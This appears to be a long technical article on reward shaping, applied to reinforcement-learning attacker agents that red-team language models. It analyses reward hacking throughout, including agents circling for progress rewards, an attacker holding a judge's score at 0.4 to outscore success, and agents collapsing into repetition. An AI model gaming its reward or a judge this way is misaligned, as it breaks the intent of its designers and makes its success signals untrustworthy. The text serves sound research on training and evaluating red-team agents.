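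A discount can make finishing worthwhile again. Suppose the agent starts four steps from the goal. At γ = 0.99, riding straight there is worth about 103 points and circling forever about 51, so the best policy is to finish. At γ = 0.999, finishing is worth about 106 and circling about 501. With γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, only the cap on an attempt's length limits circling, so the best policy is to circle until just enough steps remain to reach the goal.

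An attacker that converses with its target could behave the same way. Suppose a judge scores every reply from 0 to 1, the attacker's reward is the sum of these scores, and the conversation ends at the first success or after ten turns. An attack that succeeds on the third turn, with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 1, earns 1.8. An attack that keeps the target at 0.4 for all ten turns earns 4. The designer wanted the attacker to break the target, but the attacker earns more by keeping it partly compliant for as long as possible.

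Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, collect similar cases, including a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some of these failures to rewards that are not potential-based, meaning that they don't subtract reward when the agent undoes its progress. Other designers give no reward for progress. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) cites a boat-racing agent that collected items instead of finishing the race, and gives its own security-testing agent a positive reward only for taking complete control of a machine.

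Zhai and colleagues compared rewards that an agent can collect once with rewards it can collect repeatedly. They used a small Pacman game, which the player wins by eating all the food before a ghost catches it. Agents gained 10 points for a win and lost 10 for a loss. After 2,500 training games, agents with only these rewards won 96.0% of the time, and agents that also earned 1 point for each food pellet, which they could eat only once, won 98.4%. Agents that earned both the pellet reward and 1 point for every step they survived won only 12.9%. Because they could collect the survival reward repeatedly, they concentrated on dodging the ghost, which eventually caught them.

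Language models can fall into similar loops. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems using several systems that score each step of the reasoning. With two systems, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the answers became long and almost entirely repetitive. Neither system was paired with a reward for a correct final answer, which made the failure more likely. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model had an outcome reward but still learned to repeat identical critiques late in training. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

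### A near miss that the agent cannot get past

Sometimes success still earns the highest reward, but the agent never finds it. In *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), an agent receives 1 if an attempt ends at the goal, and otherwise loses points equal to its final distance from the goal. No failure can score higher than a success, but the reward can still have a *local optimum*, a point that is better than everything nearby but not the best overall. Intermediate rewards for getting closer can create the same problem.

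In the toy task in *Keeping Your Distance*, an agent has five moves to reach a goal on a warped circular track. The distance reward measures the straight line from the agent's final position to the goal. Moves that shorten this line lead the agent to a point near the goal. From there, it can continue only by first moving farther away. With more training, nearly all attempts end at that point.

A local optimum has a *basin of attraction*, the set of policies from which further training leads to it. Suppose the distances from successive points on a track to the goal are 2, 4, 5, 7, 4 and 0, and the agent starts at the 5. An agent that improves by small changes moves to the 4, then to the 2, and stops. Training also leads any policy that usually ends to the left of the 7 to the 2. The agent learns to reach the goal only if its attempts end beyond the 7 often enough for training to reinforce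 them.

For a language-model attacker, the near but blocked point might be a vague answer that a judge rates as halfway to a failure. If a strategy that fully works starts with attempts the target rejects outright, the attacker would have to accept lower scores for a while to learn it.

An agent can fall into this trap without a physical barrier. Trott and colleagues also had an agent reproduce a pattern on a 13-by-13 grid by switching pixels on and off, starting with all of them off. If 20 of the 169 pixels belonged in the pattern, a random first switch would increase the distance to the goal 88% of the time. Their agent soon learned never to switch a pixel. With a similar reward, an agent building structures in the game Minecraft stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

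To push the agent away from such points, Trott and colleagues run two attempts from the same start with the same goal. Each attempt treats the other's final position as a place to avoid. A success still earns 1, and a failure earns:

r′ = min[0, (distance from the other attempt's end) − (distance from the goal)]

Suppose one attempt ends at the blocked point, 2 units from the goal, and the other ends 6 units from the goal and 5 from the blocked point. The plain distance reward gives them −2 and −6, so training favours the blocked point. Under the paired reward, the farther attempt gets 5 − 6 = −1, whereas two attempts that both ended at the blocked point would each get 0 − 2 = −2. Once most attempts end at that point, an attempt that ends elsewhere can therefore get a higher reward than another that ends there.

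The closer attempt receives 0, the highest reward a failed attempt can get, so training on it could still reinforce the blocked point. Trott and colleagues therefore leave it out of the update unless it reached the goal or ended within a set distance, ε, of where the farther attempt ended. When the closer attempt reaches the goal, the farther attempt gets 0 because the two distances in its reward cancel. So as the agent learns to succeed, the paired reward becomes a success-only reward.

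In a two-dimensional maze, agents with the plain distance reward learned to use a corridor at the top and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. With paired attempts, the agents reached it in all five. Two methods that used no distance reward rarely succeeded, so just removing the distance reward would not have solved the problem.

The method's success depends strongly on the choice of ε when the distance measure is badly misleading, as in a U-shaped maze with very long sides, where almost every point on the way to the goal scored worse than the blocked point. Pairing attempts would take little extra work, since attack agents often make many attempts at the same goal anyway. Measuring the distance between two text attacks is harder, because even embeddings don't reliably separate strategies. Trott and colleagues measured whether agents reached the goal but not how many ways they found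 to reach it.

### How to tell these problems apart

A developer can look for different signs of each problem in the training records.

| | Unequal visibility | Finishing pays less | Local optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Can stay level or even rise | Falls or stays low | Stalls early |
| Progress reward | Rises as the favoured exploit spreads | Keeps rising | Levels off |
| Typical attempt | A working exploit that triggers the progress reward | Unfinished, often long or repetitive | Ends at the same near miss |
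| Average shaped reward of a neglected exploit that works | Lower than the favoured exploit's, even if it succeeds as often | Lower than that of unfinished attempts | Higher than that of the near miss |

The check in the last row is the most useful because it requires only one reliable exploit that the developer already knows. Running that exploit and adding up its rewards shows whether the agent has failed to find a higher-reward option or has correctly learned to avoid a lower-reward one. More exploration may help an agent escape from a local optimum, but it won't help the bicycle agent, which would only get better at circling.

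Repeated runs can help show whether a progress reward makes some exploits more visible than others. If exploits are tied and chance decides between them, separate runs should sometimes settle on different ones, but if the progress reward breaks the tie, the runs should keep settling on the same one. An exploit with a real advantage would also be found repeatedly, so the developer needs matching runs without the progress reward to see how much narrowing the reward adds.

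### When a progress reward widens the search

A progress reward can also help an attacker find exploits that it would otherwise miss. Suppose an exploit requires five steps in a row, each with a 10% chance of happening at random. The full exploit then succeeds by accident about once in 100,000 attempts, so an attacker exploring at random has only an 18% chance of completing it at least once in 20,000 attempts. If every completed step earns a reward, the attacker can learn one step at a time, and the next step happens by chance in about one in ten attempts that complete the steps before it.

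The attacker may not keep both exploits. Suppose each of D's five steps earns a reward of 0.1 and a success earns 1. Once the attacker has mastered both, D earns 1.5 and C earns only 1, because C's steps aren't visible to the intermediate reward. This difference moves the attacker from C to D. The records of the whole run would contain both exploits, but the final attacker might use only one. Whether the developer ends up with a wider range of attacks therefore depends partly on whether they save the successful ones found during training.

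There is good evidence that progress rewards make distant goals easier to reach. On another of Zhai and colleagues' grids with three routes, all 100 agents with progress rewards reached the goal after 80 training episodes, compared with 10 of 100 without them. By episode 160, 74 of the second group reached it, so many of those agents were slower rather than permanently stuck. Zhai and colleagues explain that when all routes pass through the same checkpoints, the number of rounds of calculation depends on the longest gap between checkpoints instead of the full distance to the goal. In their example, the number of rounds falls from eight to three. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano also prove that certain shaped rewards reduce the number of samples an agent needs.

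Progress rewards can help language models too. Zhang and colleagues' own system scores each step by the logarithm of the probability that it is correct, given that all earlier steps were. Adding these scores to the reward for a correct final answer improved accuracy on all six mathematics tests, including from 76.2% to 80.4% on MATH500. The scores can't be above zero, so extra steps can't raise the total. This removes the incentive for repetition that spoiled the other systems. But none of these experiments counted how many different solutions an agent found, so they support only the first half of the argument for wider range, that progress rewards can help agents reach new solutions.

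A progress reward is most likely to widen the search when some exploits are almost impossible to find by chance. An attacker that already succeeds with several exploits gains less from the guidance and has more variety to lose. Measuring progress along a route the agent can follow is also safer than measuring straight-line distance, which may lead the agent into a dead end.

Rewards that an agent can collect only once are safer than repeatable ones, and repeatable ones should be small compared with the reward for success. Zhai and colleagues cite OpenAI's agent for the game Dota 2, which earned 5 points for a win and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, but only 0.006 for gaining gold.

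Even a harmless progress reward may not speed up learning. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) trained agents to walk along a chain of 60 positions. Agents that received the same reward at every checkpoint learned more slowly than agents that received only a step penalty and a reward at the goal. Agents whose checkpoint rewards increased toward the goal learned faster than both. In the densest design, which assigned a reward to every position, Sowerby and colleagues kept every reward before the goal negative so that staying short of the goal was never more attractive than reaching it.

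The most important condition for range is that different routes offer similar total credit for progress. Designers can check this on a grid where they placed the doors themselves. Meeting this condition is much harder for an attack agent, because its designer doesn't yet know all the exploits it might find.

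## What does potential-based shaping guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Potential-based shaping gives every route the same total credit for progress, even if the designer doesn't know what the routes are. It takes back any credit collected during an attempt by the time the attempt ends, so an attacker gains no extra credit by circling, stalling or taking the route where progress is easiest to see. But the guarantee covers only which policies are best, and an attacker that uses a single exploit can be as good as any other by that standard.

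### The theorem and its proof

The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, usually higher for states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward equal to the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever values the designer picks for Φ. A poor choice of Φ may still slow the agent's learning.

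The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Mathematicians call this kind of cancellation telescoping. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left, and for an attempt with N steps the result is

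shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the middle term disappears. Every attempt that starts in s₀ then loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The average over many attempts also falls by Φ(s₀), even if the environment is random. Shaping therefore doesn't change which of two policies is better, or by how much. The same argument applies from any later state s, where shaping lowers the value of every action by Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

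Potential-based shaping stops the bicycle on the short track from earning points by going back and forth. Suppose the potential is 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the four positions before the goal and 0 at the goal, with γ = 1. A step forward between these four positions still earns 3 points, but a step back now loses 3. With the penalty of 1 point per step, going forward and back loses 2 points. An agent that rides straight to the goal gains 9 points of shaping on its first three steps and loses all 9 on the last, so its total is 96, the same as with no shaping.

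Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this half of the theorem relies on an assumption about how states can follow one another, which later work weakened. Because of the converse, the designer has to check every other progress reward case by case, although not all of them do harm in every task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone, which an agent can't collect repeatedly but which can still change the attempts it prefers. The reward of 0.3 on route A in the earlier example was a bonus of this kind.

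### Two conditions that are easy to break

The discount in F must match the discount in the return. Suppose γ is 0.95 but the designer uses the undiscounted difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the midpoint of route A has a potential of 0.3. An attacker that reaches the midpoint and stays there forever keeps 0.3, which is more than the roughly 0.2 it would get by finishing. Under the correct formula, it gets 0.285 for reaching the midpoint and loses 0.015 for each further step there. The discounted total of those losses is exactly 0.285, so they cancel the reward for reaching the midpoint. When training sums rewards without a discount, as language-model training usually does, F should also use γ = 1.

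The potential must also be zero wherever an attempt ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why with an agent that can end in either of two states. The first has a reward of 100 points and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first gives 100 + 10γ and entering the second gives 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

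Grześ shows that leaving out the shaping reward on the last step doesn't fix the problem, because the agent keeps the shaping reward it collected earlier. On route A, the attacker would keep the 0.3 it collected at the midpoint, which brings back the original problem. The shaping reward on the last step has to be −Φ(s), where s is the state the agent is leaving.

This applies to attempts that run out of time as well as to those that succeed. Attackers usually have a limited number of turns, and the state in which the limit cuts them off counts as an end state for that attempt. (In another attempt that passes through the same state and continues, it can keep its normal potential.)

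In the earlier example, an attacker received more reward by holding a judge's score at 0.4 for ten turns than by succeeding on the third. If the latest score is used as the potential, the stalling attacker gains 0.4 on the first turn, gains nothing on the next eight, and loses 0.4 on the tenth, for a total of 0. The successful attacker gains 0.4 on the first turn and nothing on the second. On the third it loses 0.4 but receives 1 for the success, so its total is 1, which is now higher than the total for stalling.

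The potential here depends on a conversation rather than a position on a track, which the theorem allows as long as the state includes everything the score depends on. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the result, under the same two conditions, for agents that act over many turns, with a potential that can depend on the whole history before each action. Scores that depend on the action itself need more care. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) report that one proposed formula for potentials that depend on both actions and time was later found not to preserve the optimal policy. Their more general test requires that the expected leftover, γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t, not depend on the action the agent takes at step t. They use this test to put novelty bonuses into potential form.

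### Potentials that change during training

An attack agent's measure of progress may not stay fixed. The developer might retrain the judge, or learn the potential from the agent's own attempts. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if each state's potential is the one it had when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

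Here t and t′ are the times when the agent reached s and s′. Suppose the agent receives 0.3 for reaching a state and the judge then revises that state's score to 0.5. The amount subtracted when the agent leaves must still be 0.3. Subtracting 0.5 would leave the agent 0.2 worse off for having taken that route, and the sum would no longer telescope. The potential never has to converge. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the result with random potentials that kept changing throughout training.

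This tolerance makes it possible to base the potential on a fallible model's output. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, had a small vision-language model compare pairs of images from simulated robot tasks and pick the one that looked closer to the goal, then trained a potential on its choices. Wrong choices make the guidance less useful but don't change which policies are optimal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that the reward functions language models write in systems such as Text2Reward and Eureka aren't in potential form, so a mistake in them can change the agent's objective.

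Müller and Kudenko also kept the potential below 0.9 when the reward for success was 1. On the final step, the agent receives the success reward and shaping subtracts the potential, so finishing always yields at least 0.1. With a potential of 1.5 just before the goal, the final step would have a reward of −0.5. The best policy would be unchanged, but an agent that hasn't yet learned to estimate total reward accurately might avoid finishing.

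### The two routes again

Suppose routes A and B each succeed in 20% of attempts, but only A shows visible progress. Let the potential Φ be 0.3 at the midpoint of A and zero everywhere else, including the start and the end, with a discount factor of γ = 1.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping reward on the first half | +0.3 | 0 |
| Shaping reward on the second half | −0.3 | 0 |
| Average success reward | 0.2 | 0.2 |
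| Average total | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two routes are tied again, as they were before the designer added the plain progress bonus. If B succeeded 40% of the time, it would be worth 0.4, and the attacker would now have reason to prefer it.

Routes A and B have equal total rewards, but the attacker gets a positive signal about A halfway through the attempt and no signal about B until the end. This difference in timing can still determine which route it learns.

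### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

*Q-learning* is a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get by taking action a in state s and acting as well as it can afterwards. After each move it shifts the estimate part of the way toward what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the shift, and the term in square brackets is the error in the old estimate. With shaping, the error becomes

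r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is the same as

r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the same error as that of an agent that gets no shaping reward but whose estimates are all higher by Φ. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) uses this to prove that the two agents always make identical corrections if they have the same experiences. Within each state, Φ(s) raises every action's estimate by the same amount, so the agents also rank the actions identically. They behave alike under any rule that depends only on differences between estimates. This includes the greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, and the common variant that occasionally chooses at random instead.

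A fixed potential is therefore equivalent to a set of opening guesses, which experience gradually overwrites. This explains why shaping is harmless in the long run, but the guesses can matter a lot early on because they affect what the agent tries. Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence fails when the potential changes, because opening guesses can't reflect later revisions.

For example, suppose a greedy learner faces routes A and B, with every estimate at zero and ties broken at random. When it first steps onto A, it receives a reward of 0.3, which raises its estimate for A above zero before it knows whether the attempt will succeed. From then on it chooses A every time. Its estimate for A drifts toward the true value of 0.2 and never falls back to zero, even after a long run of failures, because each correction closes only part of the gap. Its estimate for B stays at zero because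 it never tries B after that first step onto A.

The learner settles on B only if B succeeds before the learner has tried A, and the learner then happens to choose B again, so that the success can raise the estimate at the starting point. The chance of this is one in 12. In all other runs the learner settles on A, although the two routes are worth the same. Without shaping, the learner would still settle on one route, but it would settle on each half the time.

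The result is worse when B is the better route. If B succeeds in 40% of attempts, it is the only optimal choice, with or without shaping. Yet the greedy learner ends up on A in 86% of runs with shaping and 34% without it.

None of this contradicts the theorem. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and a purely greedy agent doesn't. If the learner chose at random in 10% of attempts, it would try B in about 5% of all attempts and eventually learn B's value. How long that takes matters a lot in practice, because attack agents often train for only a few dozen updates and tend to explore less as training continues.

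Something similar happens when several agents learn at once, such as when a developer trains an attacker and its target together. Devlin and Kudenko explain that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. But shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes what they explore.

### How much depends on the starting values

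Even a perfect potential can fail to help. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained Q-learning agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the other. They used the true value of each square under the best policy as the potential. The shaped reward is then zero for every optimal move and negative for every other move, so the agent should be able to recognize a good move after trying it once.

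The effect of potential-based shaping depended on the initial Q-values. Agents that started with every Q-value at 1 or at −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Agents that started at zero learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable. Changing the starting value by 0.01 solved that problem.

Müller and Kudenko explain both failures. If estimates start too high, every move turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try all of them before it can tell which is best. If they start too low, the first move the agent tries looks better than everything it hasn't tried, so it keeps repeating that move. This is why the greedy learner stayed on route A. Wiewiora had already warned that estimates below the true values can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task.

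Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the end states. This raises or lowers the reward for each ordinary step by a fixed amount, which can cancel the mismatch with the starting estimates without changing the order in which the potential ranks those states. But the end states' potential must stay at zero, so the step into any of them carries a large extra reward or penalty, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Müller and Kudenko warn that the method is less suitable when attempts are short or when it matters which end state the agent reaches. Both conditions apply to many attack agents. The method also divides the constant by γ − 1, so it isn't available at γ = 1.

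Potentials that vary smoothly can also penalize small improvements. With γ = 0.95, a move from a potential of 0.50 to 0.52 is progress, but its shaping reward is 0.95 × 0.52 − 0.50 = −0.006. Starting from 0.50, the agent is penalized for any improvement smaller than about 0.026. The totals are still correct, but an attacker that improves in small steps would get misleading signals along the way.

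### Optimal exploits and working exploits

Suppose a target has two exploits that always work, one taking three steps and the other ten. At γ = 0.95, the short exploit is worth 0.95³, or 0.86, and the long one is worth 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, so only the short one is optimal. Shaping changes both values by the same constant, so the short exploit is still the only optimal one. A developer would want to know about both, but the theorem guarantees only that the optimal exploit stays optimal.

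Likewise, if one exploit is slightly less reliable than another, the optimal policy never uses it, with or without shaping.

With γ = 1, however, the three-step and ten-step exploits are both worth 1, and so is any policy that mixes them. An attacker that always uses one exploit is as good as one that alternates between them, before and after shaping. The theorem doesn't favor the attacker that alternates, and chance or the training method can still move the agent toward a single exploit.

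With a KL penalty there is only one ideal policy, and potential-based shaping doesn't change it. In the formula from GX-Chen and colleagues, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(R/β), then rescales them to add up to 1. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from every R, which multiplies every option by the same factor, exp(−Φ(s₀)/β), and the rescaling cancels that factor. An ideal attacker trained with shaping would therefore have exactly the same range as one trained on success alone, so a designer who adds a progress reward this way would neither narrow the ideal attacker's search nor widen it.

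### Why whole-attempt comparisons cancel the shaping

GRPO compares whole attempts at the same goal. If they all start in the same state and the potential is zero at the end, the shaping rewards in each attempt add up to −Φ(s₀). Write R for an attempt's success reward. Its advantage is then

[(R − Φ(s₀)) − (mean of R − Φ(s₀))] / (standard deviation of R) = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

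The constant lowers each attempt's reward and the group's mean by the same amount and doesn't change the spread. Suppose Φ(s₀) = 0.2 and one of four attempts succeeds. The rewards change from 1, 0, 0, 0 to 0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, and the mean falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The advantages are still +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure.

So potential-based shaping has no effect under this method, and can neither narrow the search nor speed it up. Most importantly, a group in which every attempt fails still gives no training signal, because its rewards are now all −0.2 instead of all 0.

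Other rewards can cancel out in the same calculation. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a bonus C for every correct attempt in a group. Correct attempts then earn 1 + C instead of 1, but the spread of rewards in the group also grows by a factor of 1 + C, so dividing by the spread removes the difference.

If the designer leaves the final potential in place, the shaping rewards for each attempt add up to Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), which differs between attempts. This restores a signal, but only by adding a second reward for how the attempt ended. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a learned score for the quality of a model's reasoning to its training reward, and reported gains of up to 3.9%. Such a score may well be useful, but the theorem no longer guarantees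 that errors in it leave the optimal policy unchanged, so an attack agent could learn to end every attempt in a state that looks promising but falls just short of success.

### Credit for single steps

Shaping can matter again when the training method gives each step its own credit, depending on what that credit includes. If a step is credited with its own reward and all later ones, the later shaping rewards offset any bonus for reaching a high-potential state, so shaping lowers the return from state s by Φ(s) whichever action the agent takes there. The potential then cancels in comparisons between actions in the same state, as it does in comparisons between whole attempts.

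If each step gets credit only for its own shaping reward, the deduction that cancels a bonus falls on a later step. On route A, choosing the route earns +0.3 and the next step loses 0.3. On route B, choosing the route earns 0. If all the attempts in a group fail and the method compares their opening moves using this credit alone, it favors A over B, just as it did with the plain progress bonus. The deduction doesn't correct that choice because it applies only to the step after it.

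Recent methods for language-model agents use potentials in roughly this way. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the potential of each situation as the average return of the agent's own attempts that passed through it. Suppose eight attempts start from the same point and two succeed, so the starting potential is 0.25. Four attempts, including both successes, open the same cabinet, so that situation's potential is 0.5. Opening the cabinet then earns +0.25 in all four attempts, even the two that later failed. Under GRPO, by contrast, every step in a failed attempt gets the same negative credit.

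Zheng and colleagues compare these changes in potential among actions taken in the same situation, then add the result to a more conventional step-by-step advantage. They tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. On familiar kinds of task, it completed 93.0% with their method, 72.8% with GRPO, and 90.2% with GiGPO, an earlier method that also credits individual steps. With the potential-based signal alone, it completed 80.3%. On unfamiliar tasks, the full method scored 88.7%, slightly below the 90.2% of HGPO, a competing method. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar method that also pools situations with similar meanings when it estimates potentials.

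Zheng and colleagues use potentials as a training signal and don't claim the theorem's guarantee. If none of an attack agent's attempts at a goal succeed, every estimated potential is zero, so the method gives no signal where a progress reward is most needed. If a few attempts succeed, luck can decide which route gets the credit. With four attempts on each of two routes that both succeed 20% of the time, there is a 48% chance that one route has at least one success and the other has none. Failed attempts on the lucky route then also get credit for their opening moves. Whether this narrows the range of solutions the agent finds is unknown, because Zheng and colleagues measured success but not variety.

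A much worse outcome is possible, even when the added reward looks too small to do any harm. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) rewarded language-model agents for predicting what they would observe next. At each step, the agent earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. These rewards telescope, so they could add at most 0.1 to an attempt, compared with 10 for success in ALFWorld.

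Wang's version of GRPO, however, calculated the average and standard deviation over the individual steps in a group, up to about 200 of them, instead of over the four attempts. In a group with no success, the tiny prediction rewards supplied most of the variation. Dividing by the standard deviation turned them into positive or negative advantages of 5 to 9, several times the +1.73 that a single success among four attempts would normally get. Making the reward smaller didn't help, because the division cancels the change in scale. Runs with weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 all collapsed to a success rate of 1% or less.

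The collapsed agents predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 allowed steps and completed no tasks. They had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. This is an extreme case of an intermediate reward narrowing an agent's behaviour, although Wang's agents were doing household tasks, not attacks. Neither removing the reward nor changing the normalization reversed the collapse.

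The theorem didn't cover this reward, because the potential wasn't zero at the end and depended on the agent's own predictions, which changed as it learned. But Wang traced the collapse to dividing by the standard deviation. When Wang subtracted the group average without this division, the agents succeeded 51.6% of the time, about the same as the 49.5% of ordinary GRPO agents with no prediction reward. Agents trained with neither the division nor the prediction reward succeeded 52.6% of the time, so without the division, the prediction reward did no harm but didn't improve the success rate.

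## What happens when intermediate rewards are switched on or off?

The most direct way to test whether an intermediate reward narrows an attacker is to train the same attacker with and without it, then compare the exploits each version finds. This works only if the two versions are identical apart from the reward, and if researchers measure the range of exploits as well as success. Most published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

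### A simulated car with and without a distance reward

Koren and Kochenderfer's crosswalk experiment uses adaptive stress testing, a method that looks for the likeliest way a system can fail. The attacker's reward at each step depends on what has happened:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car has hit the pedestrian | 0 |
| Time has run out without a collision | −α − β × (final distance between car and pedestrian) |
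| Any other step | −M(a) |

M(a) is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an action a is compared with normal variation. The constant α is a large penalty for ending without a collision, and β sets the weight of the distance heuristic, which gives partial credit for ending close to the car. Setting β to zero switches the heuristic off.

The penalty for unusual actions stays on throughout, and it can mislead the attacker. Suppose two attempts of 50 steps both end without a collision. In one the pedestrian behaves almost normally and M averages 0.5, and in the other the pedestrian is erratic and M averages 2.5. Without the heuristic, both attempts lose α, so they differ only in their action penalties, which total 25 points for the normal pedestrian and 125 for the erratic one (ignoring the discount). Training therefore favours the normal pedestrian. A collision with 150 points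 of action penalties would score far better than either attempt because it avoids losing α, which is 100,000, but an attacker that has never caused a collision cannot learn this. The heuristic can reverse the preference. If β is 1,000 and the erratic pedestrian ends up one metre closer to the car, that attempt loses 1,000 fewer points for distance, which is ten times the difference in action penalties.

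Koren and Kochenderfer tried three search methods. The first was deep reinforcement learning, here a neural network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), from which GRPO was later derived. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and extends the branches that have produced high rewards or that it has rarely tried. The third was Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of the points it has visited. Each method ran for 100 iterations on each of three scenarios.

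| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance heuristic | On | Off | Off |
| Pedestrian's start, from the centre of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Length of an attempt | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 100 steps of 0.05 s |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Likeliest failure of the three | No failure | No failure |
| Tree search | Failures | Likelier failures than Go-Explore | No failure |
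| Go-Explore | Failures, but the least likely | Failures | Failures |

Deep reinforcement learning did best with the heuristic and found nothing without it, but the pedestrian's starting position changed at the same time, so the heuristic may not explain the difference. From 4 metres, a pedestrian who behaves normally gets hit, so the penalty for unusual actions leads the attacker towards a collision. From 6 metres, a collision requires unusual actions, and the same penalty leads the attacker away from it. Deep reinforcement learning might have failed from 6 metres even with the heuristic, or succeeded from 4 metres without it, but Koren and Kochenderfer tested neither combination. The change from medium to hard is easier to interpret because it only divides the same five seconds into twice as many decisions, and that was enough to stop tree search from finding failures.

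The experiment also did not measure how many different kinds of failure each method found. Koren and Kochenderfer compared the likelihood of the best failure from each method. Their version of adaptive stress testing searches for the single most likely failure, so a perfect attacker would return one collision.

### How Go-Explore uses its archive

Researchers first developed Go-Explore for video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to complete several unrewarded tasks in a row. Go-Explore groups the situations an agent can reach into cells. For each cell in its archive, it stores the actions that led there.

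Go-Explore begins each attempt by picking a cell from the archive and replaying the stored actions that lead there. The agent then acts at random. It adds any new cell it reaches to the archive, and if it reaches a known cell with a better score or in fewer steps, the new route replaces the old one. An ordinary agent starts every attempt from the beginning and has to repeat a long run of lucky choices to get back to a promising point. Go-Explore avoids having to repeat that luck, provided the simulator always responds to the same actions in the same way.

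Koren and Kochenderfer define a cell by the step number and the rounded action, so the method doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. The chance of picking a cell depends on its estimated value, multiplied by roughly

1 + 0.1/√(times chosen) + 0.3/√(times visited)

Adding 0.001 to each count avoids dividing by zero. A cell that the agent has visited once but never chosen has a multiplier of about 4.5, compared with 1.04 for a cell visited and chosen 100 times. The counts affect only where an attempt starts, so the agent gets no reward for novelty.

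An archive could help the attacker find a wider range of failures, because a neglected route remains available after the attacker has found a better one. But in this version each cell keeps only one route, and two different situations share a cell if the agent reached them at the same step with similar actions. Koren and Kochenderfer then refine only the best failure. Their *backwards algorithm* starts a deep reinforcement learning agent just before the end of that failure, trains it briefly, and moves the starting point back one step at a time. This made the best failure more likely for every method that had found one. The algorithm improves a known failure and isn't designed to find different ones.

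### Stress tests that counted kinds of failure

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, did count kinds of failure. They used a similar crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians, and counted a failure whenever a car came too close to a pedestrian or to the other car. With the distance heuristic on, tree search returned 25 failures, all of the same kind. In each, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped, which gives an engineer little to work with.

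Corso and colleagues then added a reward at each failure for following a path unlike those of earlier failures. With the same number of iterations, the search found 15 failures caused by a pedestrian, 6 in which one car followed another too closely, and 4 in which a car didn't brake hard enough for a pedestrian. The entropy over kinds of failure rose from 0 to 0.94, compared with 1.10 for an even split among three kinds.

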